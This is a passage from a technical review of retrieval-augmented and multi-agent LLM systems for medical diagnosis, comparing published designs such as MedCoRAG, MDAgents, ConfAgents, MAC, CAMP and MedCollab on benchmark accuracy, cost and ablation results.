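Removing either the guidelines or the graph lowers the score by 5 to 6 points, and removing both lowers it by about 11, so the two seem to contribute separately. The panel adds 9.4 points to the trained system but only 4.6 to the untrained one, so about half of its benefit depends on the training. Without that training, MedCoRAG scores below DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. The ablation didn't test the router or the repeat search separately, so it is unclear how much the "insufficient" vote contributes. Complex cases took 33 seconds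 on average and simple ones 10.

MedCoRAG also performed much worse on some conditions than its average suggests. It identified only 15.8% of patients with liver failure and 16.7% of those with bleeding from enlarged veins in the gullet or stomach, both of which can kill quickly. In the paper's worked example, the system finds a matching guideline passage and correctly diagnoses primary biliary cholangitis in a woman with itching and jaundice. Across the test set, however, only 20.8% of its diagnoses of that disease were correct.

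### How retrieval fails and how to test for it

A search can return only evidence that supports the favoured diagnosis. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured this problem outside medicine, using short documents about fictional people and events. They gave agents a wrong starting hypothesis and recorded whether each agent found the contrary evidence, opened it and answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of this loss coincided with a large drop in how often their searches found the contrary evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 found it as often as before but still lost 15.2 points, while Claude Opus 5's accuracy did not fall.

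These failures need different fixes, so a builder should record the same steps. Better queries may help if the contrary passage never appears, but not if it appears and the agent ignores it. In Xiao and Yu's tests, instructing agents to look for opposing evidence had mixed results, and sometimes the agents opened more of it but became less accurate.

The order of the search results also affected the models' answers. When the first document supported the wrong answer, nine of the ten models chose that answer significantly more often, by 8 to 66 points. The effect mostly disappeared when the models received all the evidence in full at the start. The two conditions differed in other ways, but giving an agent a few complete passages may be safer than having it choose from a ranked list.

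Citations often fail to support a whole claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four heart and diabetes guidelines, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the wording, then a judge model checked whether the quotations supported the claim. Claude Opus 5 provided exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. In most failures, the quotations supported only part of the claim, such as one half of a sentence. A second search of the same guideline sections raised Opus 5's figure to 85.1%, so the guidelines supported most of its claims, but it often hadn't quoted enough of the text to show this.

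Automatic checks of this kind also make mistakes. In *Med-V1* (2026), GPT-5 was 70.3% accurate at judging whether a medical citation supported a claim, and the best specialised model reached 74.8%. A doctor should therefore check at least a sample. *MedCite* (2025) separately measures how many claims have support and how many citations provide it, which helps because a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

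Guidance can also be out of date, either in the collection or in the model's training. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug that European urologists dropped from their 2025 guideline after its US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. Supplying the current guideline doesn't always solve the problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that a model may keep using its outdated knowledge, or rely on a retrieved passage that is wrong.

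*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) pairs current recommendations with the earlier versions they replaced. A builder could test a retrieval system by putting both versions in its collection and checking which one the answer follows. Storing a date with every passage would let an ordinary program remove the outdated version.

The right disease may be missing from the source, or barely described. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports a median of 12 Human Phenotype Ontology findings per disease across 8,553 diseases, compared with 34 for the diseases in its test cases. Tests may therefore overstate how well ontology searches work for a typical rare disease. When an ontology-based program ranked the wrong disease first, a language model ranked the right one first 18.3% of the time, which is a good reason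 to keep the model's own suggestions alongside the retrieved ones.

DeepRare does keep them, but its disease normaliser discards any name without a close match in the databases, so it could drop a newly described disease. To test for this, a builder can delete the correct disease's entry from the source and check whether the disease still reaches the final list.

### Whether strong models still benefit

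Older evidence mostly favours retrieval. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of success by 1.35, enough to raise a model's success rate from 70% to about 76%. But Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. The choice of model mattered much more than the search method or the collection searched.

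Kim and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points on 1,278 difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA. They then improved the pipeline by having the model reason about the case before writing its query, and by filtering the results with a model trained on the experts' judgements. This version raised the accuracy of the small Llama 3.1 8B by 5.0 points, but GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower than it did without retrieval, a difference that could be due to chance. It also did not help Qwen3.5-27B, the other top performer among the nine models they tested on exam-style questions.

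This is likely because strong models have already learned most of what textbooks and common papers contain, so the retrieved passages add little and the irrelevant ones distract. Today's best models are stronger than GPT-5.4 and probably gain even less from that material. DeepRare's large gains are consistent with this explanation because it used older models and searched specialised sources on diseases that training texts rarely describe.

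Retrieval remains useful for information that a model can't have learned, such as last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocol or the patient's earlier records. Public tests rarely include any of these. For other uses, Kim and colleagues recommend comparing the system with the same model without retrieval and repeating the comparison whenever the model, search method or collection changes.

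## Deciding when a panel is needed and who sits on it

A single model answers many cases correctly, so a system that calls a panel for every patient spends most of its time on cases that didn't need one. A panel also sometimes replaces a correct first answer with a wrong one. Before choosing a panel's members, a builder therefore needs a rule for when to call one.

### Sorting cases by complexity

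In Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MDAgents*, a model makes this decision by judging how hard the question looks:

1. A moderator agent labels the question as low, moderate or high complexity.
2. A recruiter agent picks the doctors to suit the label.
3. For a low-complexity question, a single primary care agent answers directly.
4. For a moderate one, a team of specialists discusses the case for several rounds, with feedback from the moderator when they disagree.
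5. For a high-complexity one, several teams work in sequence and write reports, and a final agent decides from the reports.

Raising the metformin dose of a patient with diabetes is an example of a low-complexity case, while new breathlessness and fever in someone with chronic heart failure is a high-complexity case. The three routes took an average of 14.7, 95.5 and 226 seconds.

MDAgents scored highest on seven of ten medical question sets, mostly with GPT-4 as the backbone model. On MedQA it scored 88.7%, compared with 83.9% for the best single-agent method and 81.3% for the best fixed team. But each test used only 50 questions, so one question is worth two percentage points. On difficult cases from JAMA, the sort a panel is meant for, it scored 70.9% and a single-agent method scored 71.0%.

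When every text question was sent down the same route, accuracy was 64.2% with one agent, 71.6% with a discussing team and 65.8% with the sequence of teams, so the largest arrangement was barely better than one agent. Accuracy was 81.2% when the moderator chose the route for each question. Random labels would have given between 64% and 72%, which suggests that the moderator's labels predict which route will work.

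These labels don't seem to match doctors' judgments of complexity, though. Three physicians rated 50 MedQA questions on the same scale, and the correlation between their majority view and the ratings from four models ranged from −0.09 to 0.11. The physicians also agreed very little with each other (an intraclass correlation of about 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their majority view may not have been a reliable standard. A builder who wants to use such a label should probably test whether it predicts the benefit of a panel rather than whether doctors agree with it.

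Kim, Park and colleagues also varied the number of agents. Accuracy peaked at 83.5% with three agents. That setting used 9.3 model calls per question, while MedAgents used 20.3 with five agents.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a panel

*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has one agent answer first and then checks how uncertain that answer is. Models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns those probabilities into a set of plausible answers.

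The method needs n calibration questions with known answers. For each one, it records a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the truth surprised the model. The builder picks an acceptable error rate α, and the threshold τ is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question x, the prediction set contains every option y that would have been no more surprising than that:

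C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ τ}

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α is 0.05, so k is 95, and the 95th smallest score is 0.85. Every option with a probability of at least 0.15 stays in the set. For the invented patient with chest pain, pneumonia (0.23), pulmonary embolism (0.55) and pericarditis (0.23) all stay, so the case goes to a panel. After a positive CT angiogram, embolism would have a probability of about 0.96 and the others about 0.02 each. Only embolism would remain, so the system would accept it without a panel.

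If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the set will contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time. This holds even when the model is badly overconfident, because overconfidence on the calibration cases loosens the threshold.

However, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases, so the cases that skip the panel can have a higher error rate. If half of all cases produce a single answer, and the longer sets always include the truth, then up to 10% of the single answers can be wrong. ConfAgents also uses a different set of calibration questions for each new question, selected by similarity. This may make the threshold more relevant, but it breaks the standard proof's assumption that the new case and the calibration cases are interchangeable draws.

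Multiple-choice questions also make this easy, because the correct answer is always among the options. A hypothesis generator offers no such promise. In Rose and colleagues' test on rare diseases, GPT-4o's top five included the correct disease 72% of the time, and no threshold applied to those five names could reach 95%. (A set can also come out empty, if no option is likely enough. A builder should treat that as uncertainty too.)

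When more than one option remains, ConfAgents recruits a specialist for each field the remaining options belong to. For up to three rounds, each specialist separately writes search queries, reads passages from the Merck Manual and reports back. The specialists never talk to each other, and the original agent makes the final decision.

### What a consultation costs

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues motivate their design with a comparison on MedQA, using GPT-4o:

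| Method | Time per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 2.1 s | 48.6% |
| Self-consistency | 10.6 s | 51.2% |
| ColaCare (a panel) | 98.3 s | 60.8% |
| MedAgents (a panel) | 113.4 s | 58.8% |

They are right that this takes nearly 50 times as long, but they call the gain often marginal, and 10 to 12 points isn't marginal.

Their main results support the complaint better. Adding two worked examples to GPT-4o's instructions raised its MedQA accuracy from 56.8% to 72.4% and took no longer. The MedAgents panel reached 78.8%, about six points higher than GPT-4o with the examples, but took 61 times as long. With DeepSeek-V3, self-consistency beat the panels MedAgents, MDAgents and ReConcile, which beat a direct answer by at most 2.5 points and took 14 to 29 times as long.

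ConfAgents kept nearly all of its panel's benefit when it sent the panel only the questions that conformal prediction marked as uncertain. With DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA, this gave 75.7% accuracy at 66 seconds per question, compared with 76.5% at 193 seconds when every question went to the panel. The 0.8-point difference is well within the margin of error. Using a simple confidence threshold instead was less accurate and slower than conformal prediction, at 67.8% and 110 seconds. The threshold apparently sent more questions to the panel, but the wrong ones.

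A weak backbone model can also be slower than a strong one in this design. GPT-4o mini took 19 seconds per question and got 55% right, while GPT-4o took 9 seconds and got 77%, presumably because the smaller model was uncertain more often, which triggered extra help.

Uncertain cases can go to a person instead of a panel of agents. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) describes AT-CXR, a chest X-ray system that decides when to defer to a radiologist. A person is likely to give a more independent second opinion than a panel running on the same model that was uncertain.

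### Fixed teams, recruiters and trained routers

The simplest way to choose a panel is to use the same members for every case. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024) did this with GPT-4 on 16 case reports in which a cognitive bias had led to a misdiagnosis. The best team had four agents, including one assigned to spot biases, and was significantly more accurate than the human answers. In one case it found a collapsed lung that the original doctors had overlooked. Sixteen cases are too few to say that four is the right number of agents, and the paper notes that the best number may vary.

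A fixed team is easy to test because every case goes through the same steps, but some of its members will be irrelevant to a given case. A recruiter agent like the one in MDAgents reduces this problem by reading the case before choosing the team. Its choices are mostly sensible. For chest X-rays, it usually recruited radiologists and pulmonologists, but also experts in biomedical informatics, who would not normally help to read an X-ray.

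Both approaches settle the membership before anyone has given an opinion. In Vayani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoute*, a trained router picks one specialist at a time, and its choice depends on what the previous ones wrote:

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini suggests three to seven specialists for each question in the data. The most frequent suggestions become the pool.
2. The router, a small network built on GPT-2, reads the question and picks the first specialist.
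3. That specialist's diagnosis goes into a shared record, and the router uses it to pick the next one or stop.
4. A moderator agent reads the whole record and gives the final diagnosis.

Nobody knows the ideal sequence of specialists for a question, so the router learns by reinforcement. It tries several sequences and receives a reward of 0.98ˡ if the final answer is correct, where l is the number of steps, and nothing if it is wrong. The reward for a correct answer is 0.94 after three steps and 0.82 after ten, which puts only mild pressure on the router to stop early. In the published example, a cardiologist, a thoracic surgeon and a haematologist all look at the same enlarged heart and largely agree.

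All the specialists are GPT-4.1 mini in different roles. The comparison includes the same model alone and MAM, a panel that picks its specialists at the start:

| Test set | GPT-4.1 mini alone | MAM | MedRoute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (exam questions) | 85.9% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 34.5% | 37.3% | 38.6% |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 58.6% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| DeepLesion (CT lesions) | 45.4% | 40.1% | 45.5% |
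| PathVQA (pathology images) | 40.6% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

MAM did worse than the single model on four of the five sets, so a badly chosen panel can be worse than none. However, part of MAM's code was not public, and the MedRoute team had to reconstruct it, which may have hurt MAM's scores. MedRoute beat the single model on all five sets, but by 0.7 points or less on images. On DeepLesion, the lead was about five questions out of 4,736.

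It is also unclear how much the training contributed. Vayani and colleagues compared two designs for the router's final layer and two backbone models, but they didn't compare the trained router with an untrained one or with random choices. The gain on MedQA could come from having several opinions and a moderator, whoever gave the opinions. GPT-4.1 mini also judged the answers for both the training reward and the final scores, so the router may have learned partly what GPT-4.1 mini scores highly, along with the medicine.

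The recruiter seems the reasonable default for a builder. A router needs training data and has to be retrained when the pool changes, and its advantage over a good recruiter is untested. MedCoRAG's simpler router, which only separates simple from complex cases, avoids most of that work.

### The Multi-Agent Conversation framework

Chen and colleagues published one of the best-known fixed panels, Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), in 2025. Four doctor agents with different areas of focus or styles of reasoning discuss a case, and a fifth agent supervises them. The doctors revise their diagnoses as they read each other's arguments. The supervisor challenges them, points out disagreements and ends the discussion when the diagnoses stop changing, or after 13 turns.

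The test used 302 rare-disease cases in two forms. The first consultation gave the panel limited information, and the follow-up gave it everything. Spieser and colleagues report these results:

| | GPT-4 alone | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis correct, first consultation | 19.65% | 34.11% |
| Correct diagnosis among the possible ones, first consultation | 34.55% | 48.12% |
| Recommended tests helpful, first consultation | 58.17% | 78.26% |
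| Most likely diagnosis correct, follow-up | 37.86% | 53.86% |

Nearly all of MAC's 14.5-point gain at the first consultation was available without a panel, by letting one model do more work. On the same cases, self-consistency reached 32.45%, only 1.7 points (about five patients) below MAC. Self-Refine, in which one model criticises and rewrites its own answer, reached 32.01%. MAC used more than 6,000 tokens and the direct answer used 118, so the headline comparison is mostly between a long deliberation and a very short reply.

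Additional patient information also helped more than the panel did. GPT-4 alone scored higher at the follow-up (37.86%) than the full panel did at the first consultation (34.11%).

This study used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. A current reasoning model answering on its own already does much of the checking that the discussion made GPT-4 do, so the gap between 19.65% and 34.11% is weak evidence of how much a panel would add today.

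### Panels with models from different companies

If every doctor in a panel is the same model, they tend to miss the same diseases. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing models from different companies helps. They ran the MAC framework with three doctors: OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared this panel with each model alone and with panels of three copies of the same model. In the main tests, the supervisor was o4-mini and the doctors all had the same generic instructions, so only the doctors' models differed.

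The test set had 498 rare-disease cases from RareBench and 165 complex case reports from DiagnosisArena. The team chose reports published in 2024 to reduce leakage, but models released in 2025 could still have been trained on them.

| Setup | RareBench top-1 | RareBench top-10 | DiagnosisArena top-1 | DiagnosisArena top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemini alone | 37.6% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 31.5% |
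| Claude alone | 29.4% | 55.4% | 19.4% | 29.7% |
| Three o4-mini | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Three Gemini | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Three Claude | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| One of each | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% | 49.1% |

The mixed panel came first in every column. Its clearest lead was in top-10 accuracy on RareBench, where it beat the best one-company panel by 4.3 points. This fits the proposed explanation that models from different companies have different knowledge, so together they list more of the right diseases. Three copies of Gemini did worse than Gemini alone on RareBench, perhaps because they reinforced each other's mistakes.

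Ranking the right disease first is another matter. On DiagnosisArena, the mixed panel's top-1 lead over three copies of o4-mini is a single case.

The choice of supervisor may also explain some of these results. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini and Claude scored about 20% alone but 33% to 34% in panels of their own copies. o4-mini supervised both panels and scored 32.1% alone. The supervisor writes the final list, so o4-mini could have supplied many of the answers. Results were similar on MME, a 40-case part of RareBench. Three copies of o4-mini scored 15.0% with o4-mini supervising and 32.5% with Gemini supervising, which is close to the 30.0% that Gemini scored alone.

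Yuan and colleagues tested the mixed panel on MME with three different supervisors. It beat the best one-company panel by 5 to 15 points each time, though that is only two to six cases. It also had the highest top-1 score on RareBench under a second scoring method that didn't use o4-mini as the judge. The advantage looks real but small, and they didn't test the cheaper alternative of asking each of the panel's three models once and merging their lists.

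An earlier study, *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (2024), had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google revise their diagnoses after reading each other's analyses. It then used a Meta model from outside the panel to make the final decision by identifying the majority view.

On a panel of different models, the others can also outvote the one that is right. In one case, the o4-mini doctor began with the correct diagnosis, a kidney disease called focal segmental glomerulosclerosis. Gemini and Claude favoured metabolic and hormonal disorders that explained the patient's other findings. The correct disease had dropped off the list by the third doctor's turn, and o4-mini then abandoned it too. When all three doctors were o4-mini, the correct disease stayed in first place throughout.

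Even the published success contained an error. The patient had a small jaw and cleft palate (Pierre Robin sequence), a high palate and an "abnormal thorax". Gemini suggested cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, which causes gaps in the ribs at the back, and the o4-mini doctor then ranked it first. This is how a mixed panel should work, but in the next turn Gemini treated "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a reported finding, and Claude called it game-changing. Rib gaps were not in the opening prompt. The agents had turned a feature of the suspected disease into a finding about the patient, and the supervisor cited it as the basis for the unanimous and correct diagnosis. A program that checks every cited finding against the original case would have caught this error.

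### Does a job title add any knowledge?

A role can only direct a model to knowledge it already has. For example, a model told that it is a cardiologist might suggest a rhythm disorder as a cause of fainting when it would otherwise have stopped at dehydration. But asking it to consider the heart, or simply asking it again, might bring the same benefit.

The evidence on whether panel members need specialised roles is mostly indirect. Yuan and colleagues removed the roles from MAC, and their mixed panel still came out ahead, so a panel can gain without them. They also suggest that the missing roles may be why some panels of identical models did worse than one model alone. If so, the roles helped by making the agents differ, not by making any of them an expert. Running the same-model panels with and without roles would have tested this.

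Other results show that assigning specialist roles does not always improve accuracy. MAM and MedRoute both assigned specialties to GPT-4.1 mini, and one mostly lowered its accuracy while the other raised it. In MeDxAgent, the nine specialists lowered accuracy when added without the other components but raised it in the full system. The effect seems to depend heavily on how the rest of the system uses the specialists' opinions.

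A cleaner experiment would keep the case, the model and the number of calls fixed and change only the agent's title, using "cardiologist", "doctor" and "dermatologist" in turn. If the cardiologist is no better than the dermatologist on heart cases, the title adds only variety. The number of calls matters because each extra specialist is also an extra attempt at the question, a problem that compute-matched comparisons address.

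There are more dependable ways to make an agent a specialist. ConfAgents has each agent search for its own evidence, and MedCoRAG trained its specialists on examples from a larger model. *RareAgents* gave a team built on Llama 3.1 memory and medical tools as well as roles, and reports better results than GPT-4o on rare diseases. Each agent can also be given a different backbone model or a distinct task, such as looking for biases or checking findings against the record.

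Titles can also mislead users. A doctor may give more weight to a dissenting opinion from "the cardiologist" than to the same opinion from an unnamed model, even if the same model wrote both. Labelling each opinion with its backbone model and the sources searched would help the doctor judge how independent the opinions are.

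## Running the discussion and combining the opinions

After choosing a panel's members, a builder has to decide whether they see each other's opinions and who makes the final decision. The panel may report a wrong diagnosis even if one agent has the right one.

### Four ways to reach a decision

| Procedure | What each agent sees | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | Only the case | A program that counts the votes | Self-consistency |
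| Debate in rounds | The other agents' answers and reasons | A vote after the last round | ReConcile |
| Supervisor | The discussion so far | One agent that reads everything | MAC |
| Delphi rounds | Feedback on the group's answers, after giving its own | A final ranking or vote | Social Chain of Thought |

The Delphi method comes from human expert panels. Experts answer separately, read a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They usually don't know who gave which answer, so a senior person's name can't sway the others.

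Many systems combine these procedures. In the framework from *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, the specialists discuss the case until a majority agree, and a judge agent decides only if they reach the round limit without a majority. ReConcile weights its final vote by each agent's confidence, which helps only if the more confident agents are right more often.

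### What a vote can add

Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and answer independently, a majority vote raises accuracy to about 84%. If all five always give the same answer, accuracy stays at 70%. If they give the same answer in half the cases and answer independently in the rest, accuracy is about 77%.

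On hard cases, the same arithmetic works against the panel. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, an independent majority is right 32% of the time. (In open diagnosis, the wrong votes may be spread over several diseases, so the right one could still win with two votes out of five.)

In this simple model, the share of cases in which all the agents give the same answer equals the correlation between their errors. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) measured that correlation for Qwen-2.5-32B and found 0.69 between agents with the same role and 0.65 between agents with different specialist roles. With those values, five agents would reach 74.2% with the same role and 74.8% with different roles, a gain of about half a percentage point. This estimate is rough because the agents in the study wrote lists of diagnoses rather than single answers.

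### What discussion does to the votes

Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, recorded every vote before and after a discussion. They used a simplified version of MedAgents, with three specialists who voted separately, read a short report of all their analyses and voted once more. The results for 1,272 MedQA questions were:

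| | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first votes' majority | 84.1% | 90.7% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy after discussion | 83.3% | 90.7% | 67.1% |
| Accuracy of self-consistency, five samples | 86.3% | 91.7% | 71.5% |
| Unanimous before discussion | 81.2% | 90.3% | 55.8% |
| Unanimous after discussion | 96.8% | 96.1% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy when unanimous before | 89.9% | 94.0% | 79.9% |
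| Accuracy when unanimous after | 84.5% | 92.0% | 70.9% |

The discussion hardly changed accuracy, and self-consistency did better with five model calls than the discussion did with nine. The agents agreed much more often after the discussion, but their agreement was a worse guide to whether they were right. Before the discussion, a randomly chosen correct answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 67% to 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Afterwards, this fell to 54% to 57%, where chance would give 50%.

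Conformity explains most of this. When the first votes split two to one, a lone agent with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong answer 59% to 72% of the time, across MedQA and a set of 2,000 Vietnamese exam questions. A lone agent with a wrong answer switched only slightly more often, 63% to 78% of the time. In a simulation where only agents with wrong answers switched, the panel became just as unanimous, but its agreement stayed nearly as informative as before the discussion.

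Using three different models did not fix the problem on the Vietnamese questions, and neither did having the agents read each other's full analyses instead of the short report. Agreement still became less informative in both cases. Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a kidney case on which their mixed-vendor panel failed, and they argue that a supervisor has to protect a correct minority.

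These were mid-sized open models, and Qwen3 ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models may conform less. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured conformity outside medicine, with seven other agents present. When none of the others dissented from the wrong answer, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time, and models with 4 billion or fewer 27.8% of the time. Nguyen Van and colleagues found much higher rates, perhaps because models are unsure about the questions that split a panel. *Silent Dissent* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models conformed more when they were uncertain. It also found that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally, so a changed vote doesn't necessarily mean the argument changed what the model represents.

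Some gains attributed to debate may also come from voting. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier work in which debating agents and independent ones were about equally accurate when both used the same method of combining answers.

### CAMP: abstaining and weighing arguments

Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, describe CAMP, in which specialists can abstain and an agent weighs their arguments only when they disagree:

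1. An agent acting as the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, reads the hospital note and accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis. It then picks three specialists and tells each one which evidence to focus on.
2. Each specialist separately votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or stays neutral. It also gives a quotation from the note, a confidence score and a reason.
3. If the specialists who took a side all agree and outnumber the neutral ones, their decision stands.
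4. If they agree but don't outnumber the neutral ones, or if everyone is neutral, the attending physician's first judgement stands.
5. If at least one specialist votes to keep a diagnosis and another to refuse it, the attending physician reads their arguments and decides.

Abstaining is useful because every specialist has to consider every diagnosis. In one case, an addiction specialist had to assess a narrowed artery in the neck, and a forced vote would have been close to a guess.

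In the published example of a conflict, two specialists reject a diagnosis of mastitis (an inflamed breast) because the patient has no fever or other general signs of inflammation and imaging shows no abscess. The infectious disease specialist votes to keep it because the breast is red and swollen. The attending physician correctly accepts the diagnosis, reasoning that the missing signs would appear only later in the illness.

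Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 MIMIC-IV notes, each with 6 to 12 candidate diagnoses of which one to three were correct. The results are F1 scores:

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 78.7 | 75.8 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| Majority vote | 85.8 | 74.0 | 78.2 | Not tested |
| Critic challenges the first answer | 83.1 | 75.6 | 85.6 | Not tested |
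| CAMP | 87.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 | 91.3 |

The gain is clearest with GPT-OSS. With Llama, a plain majority vote came within 1.7 points of CAMP and used about 40% as many tokens. With Gemma, CAMP scored slightly lower than the critic. With GPT-5.4, the strongest model, CAMP added only 1.4 points.

Some of the gain over one model may come from the wording of the task. The single model had to select the correct diagnoses, while the agents in the majority vote had to decide on each candidate separately. Every call also ran at temperature 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. This probably explains why self-consistency scored only 78.9 with Llama, and it suggests that having several voters wasn't the main reason the majority vote scored 85.8. One model that decided on each candidate separately might get much of the benefit.

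More specialists did seem to help CAMP. On a sample of 200 cases, three specialists scored 4.1 points higher than one, but adding up to four more brought no further gain. The value of the final arbitration is less clear, because Lu and colleagues support it with selected cases and don't report how often it overturned a correct majority.

### MedCollab: structured arguments and linked diseases

MedCollab replaces free discussion with a form. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedCollab*, have a general practitioner agent choose up to five specialists from 23 departments. Each specialist's opinion has five fields: the issue (such as what explains a patient's anaemia), a position (a proposed diagnosis), an argument, evidence from the patient's record, and supporting medical knowledge. A verifier agent then scores each opinion:

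score = (E + K + P + (1 − C)) / 4

E is support from the record, K is support from medical knowledge, P is plausibility and C is contradiction, each from 0 to 1. The system accepts opinions that score at least 0.7. An opinion with E = 0.9, K = 0.8, P = 0.7 and C = 0.2 scores 0.8 and is accepted.

The system then links the accepted diagnoses into a chain, such as trauma → rib fracture → haemothorax (blood around the lung) → anaemia. This keeps the panel from treating four stages of one injury as rival explanations. A chain's score is the sum of its links' scores, so adding a link can never lower the total. The system therefore relies on separate checks for evidence and contradictions to keep weak links out.

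Agents that argue badly lose influence. After each round, the system multiplies an agent's weight by e^(−0.8σ), where σ is 1 minus its average score, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. After one round, an agent that averages 0.5 has 73% as much weight as one that averages 0.9. After four rounds, the maximum, it has 28% as much.

MedCollab, with GPT-4o as its backbone model, got 76.9% of 1,500 ClinicalBench cases right, while GPT-4o answering directly got 65.5%. On 983 MIMIC-IV cases, the figures were 57.7% and 53.4%.

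The ablation results are puzzling because accuracy on ClinicalBench fell to 49.7% without the verifier's checks and 52.9% without the disease chains, both far below GPT-4o alone. Either the rest of the panel lowers accuracy considerably and these parts more than make up for it, or removing them broke the system in a way that a simpler design would avoid. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test the panel without its structured form, so the benefit of that form is unknown.

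### Social Chain of Thought: a Delphi-style panel

Coburn and colleagues' system takes five specialists through seven rounds:

1. Each specialist assesses the case and rates how relevant its own specialty is.
2. Each identifies anything that needs immediate treatment.
3. Each separately lists its most likely diagnoses.
4. The system merges these into one unranked list.
5. The specialists support, challenge or stay neutral on each diagnosis. They then question each other, and defend or revise their positions.
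6. Each ranks the diagnoses, and its top three receive 3, 2 and 1 points (a Borda count). The system multiplies these points by the specialist's weight and adds them up.
7. The specialists add any dangerous disease that the list has missed.

Round 5 is closer to a debate than to a traditional Delphi panel, because the agents address each other directly.

The weights are questionable. An agent gains influence by proposing more diagnoses and citing more evidence for each, but the formula doesn't check whether the evidence is correct. A long answer containing words such as "guidelines" and "pathophysiology" can double the agent's weight. A cap of twice the panel's median weight limits how much influence an agent can gain this way.

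The test used the 570 notes on which Zhou and colleagues had tested Dual-Inf, with the physicians' lists as the reference. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the results were:

| Setup | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| 35 samples combined by majority vote | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| One agent taken through the rounds | 47.6% | 58.0% |
| Three agents | 56.2% | 53.3% |
| Five agents | 60.7% | 50.9% |

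This is better evidence for a panel than most, because 35 samples, one for each agent in each round, did not match the panel's recall. One agent taken through the rounds mainly removed diagnoses from its list, while five agents added more correct ones. However, all 35 samples used the same prompt. A stronger baseline would ask the model to consider a different specialty each time and merge the lists without discussion.

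Other models gained recall but lost precision. With GPT-5.4 nano, recall rose from 48.8% to 60.8% and precision fell from 42.8% to 35.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on 100 cases, recall rose by 4.4 points and precision fell by 5.2. F1 fell for four of the eight models, including all three commercial ones. A doctor might accept a few extra diagnoses if they are dangerous and worth ruling out, but Coburn and colleagues didn't score such diagnoses separately.

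### Cases chosen because the first diagnosis was wrong

The best team in the study of 16 misdiagnoses caused by cognitive bias also had an agent whose job was to question the first diagnosis. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations*, reported early results from that team. A junior doctor gave the first diagnosis, a second junior challenged it, a senior doctor pointed out possible biases, and a recorder summarised the discussion. The first junior then gave a new leading diagnosis and one alternative. (Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a similar critic, called Dr. Challenger.)

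Ke and colleagues ran each case five times. The first diagnosis was right in none of the 80 runs, and the leading diagnosis after discussion was right in 57. But the individual results in the paper's table add up to 52, so the reported total may be slightly too high.

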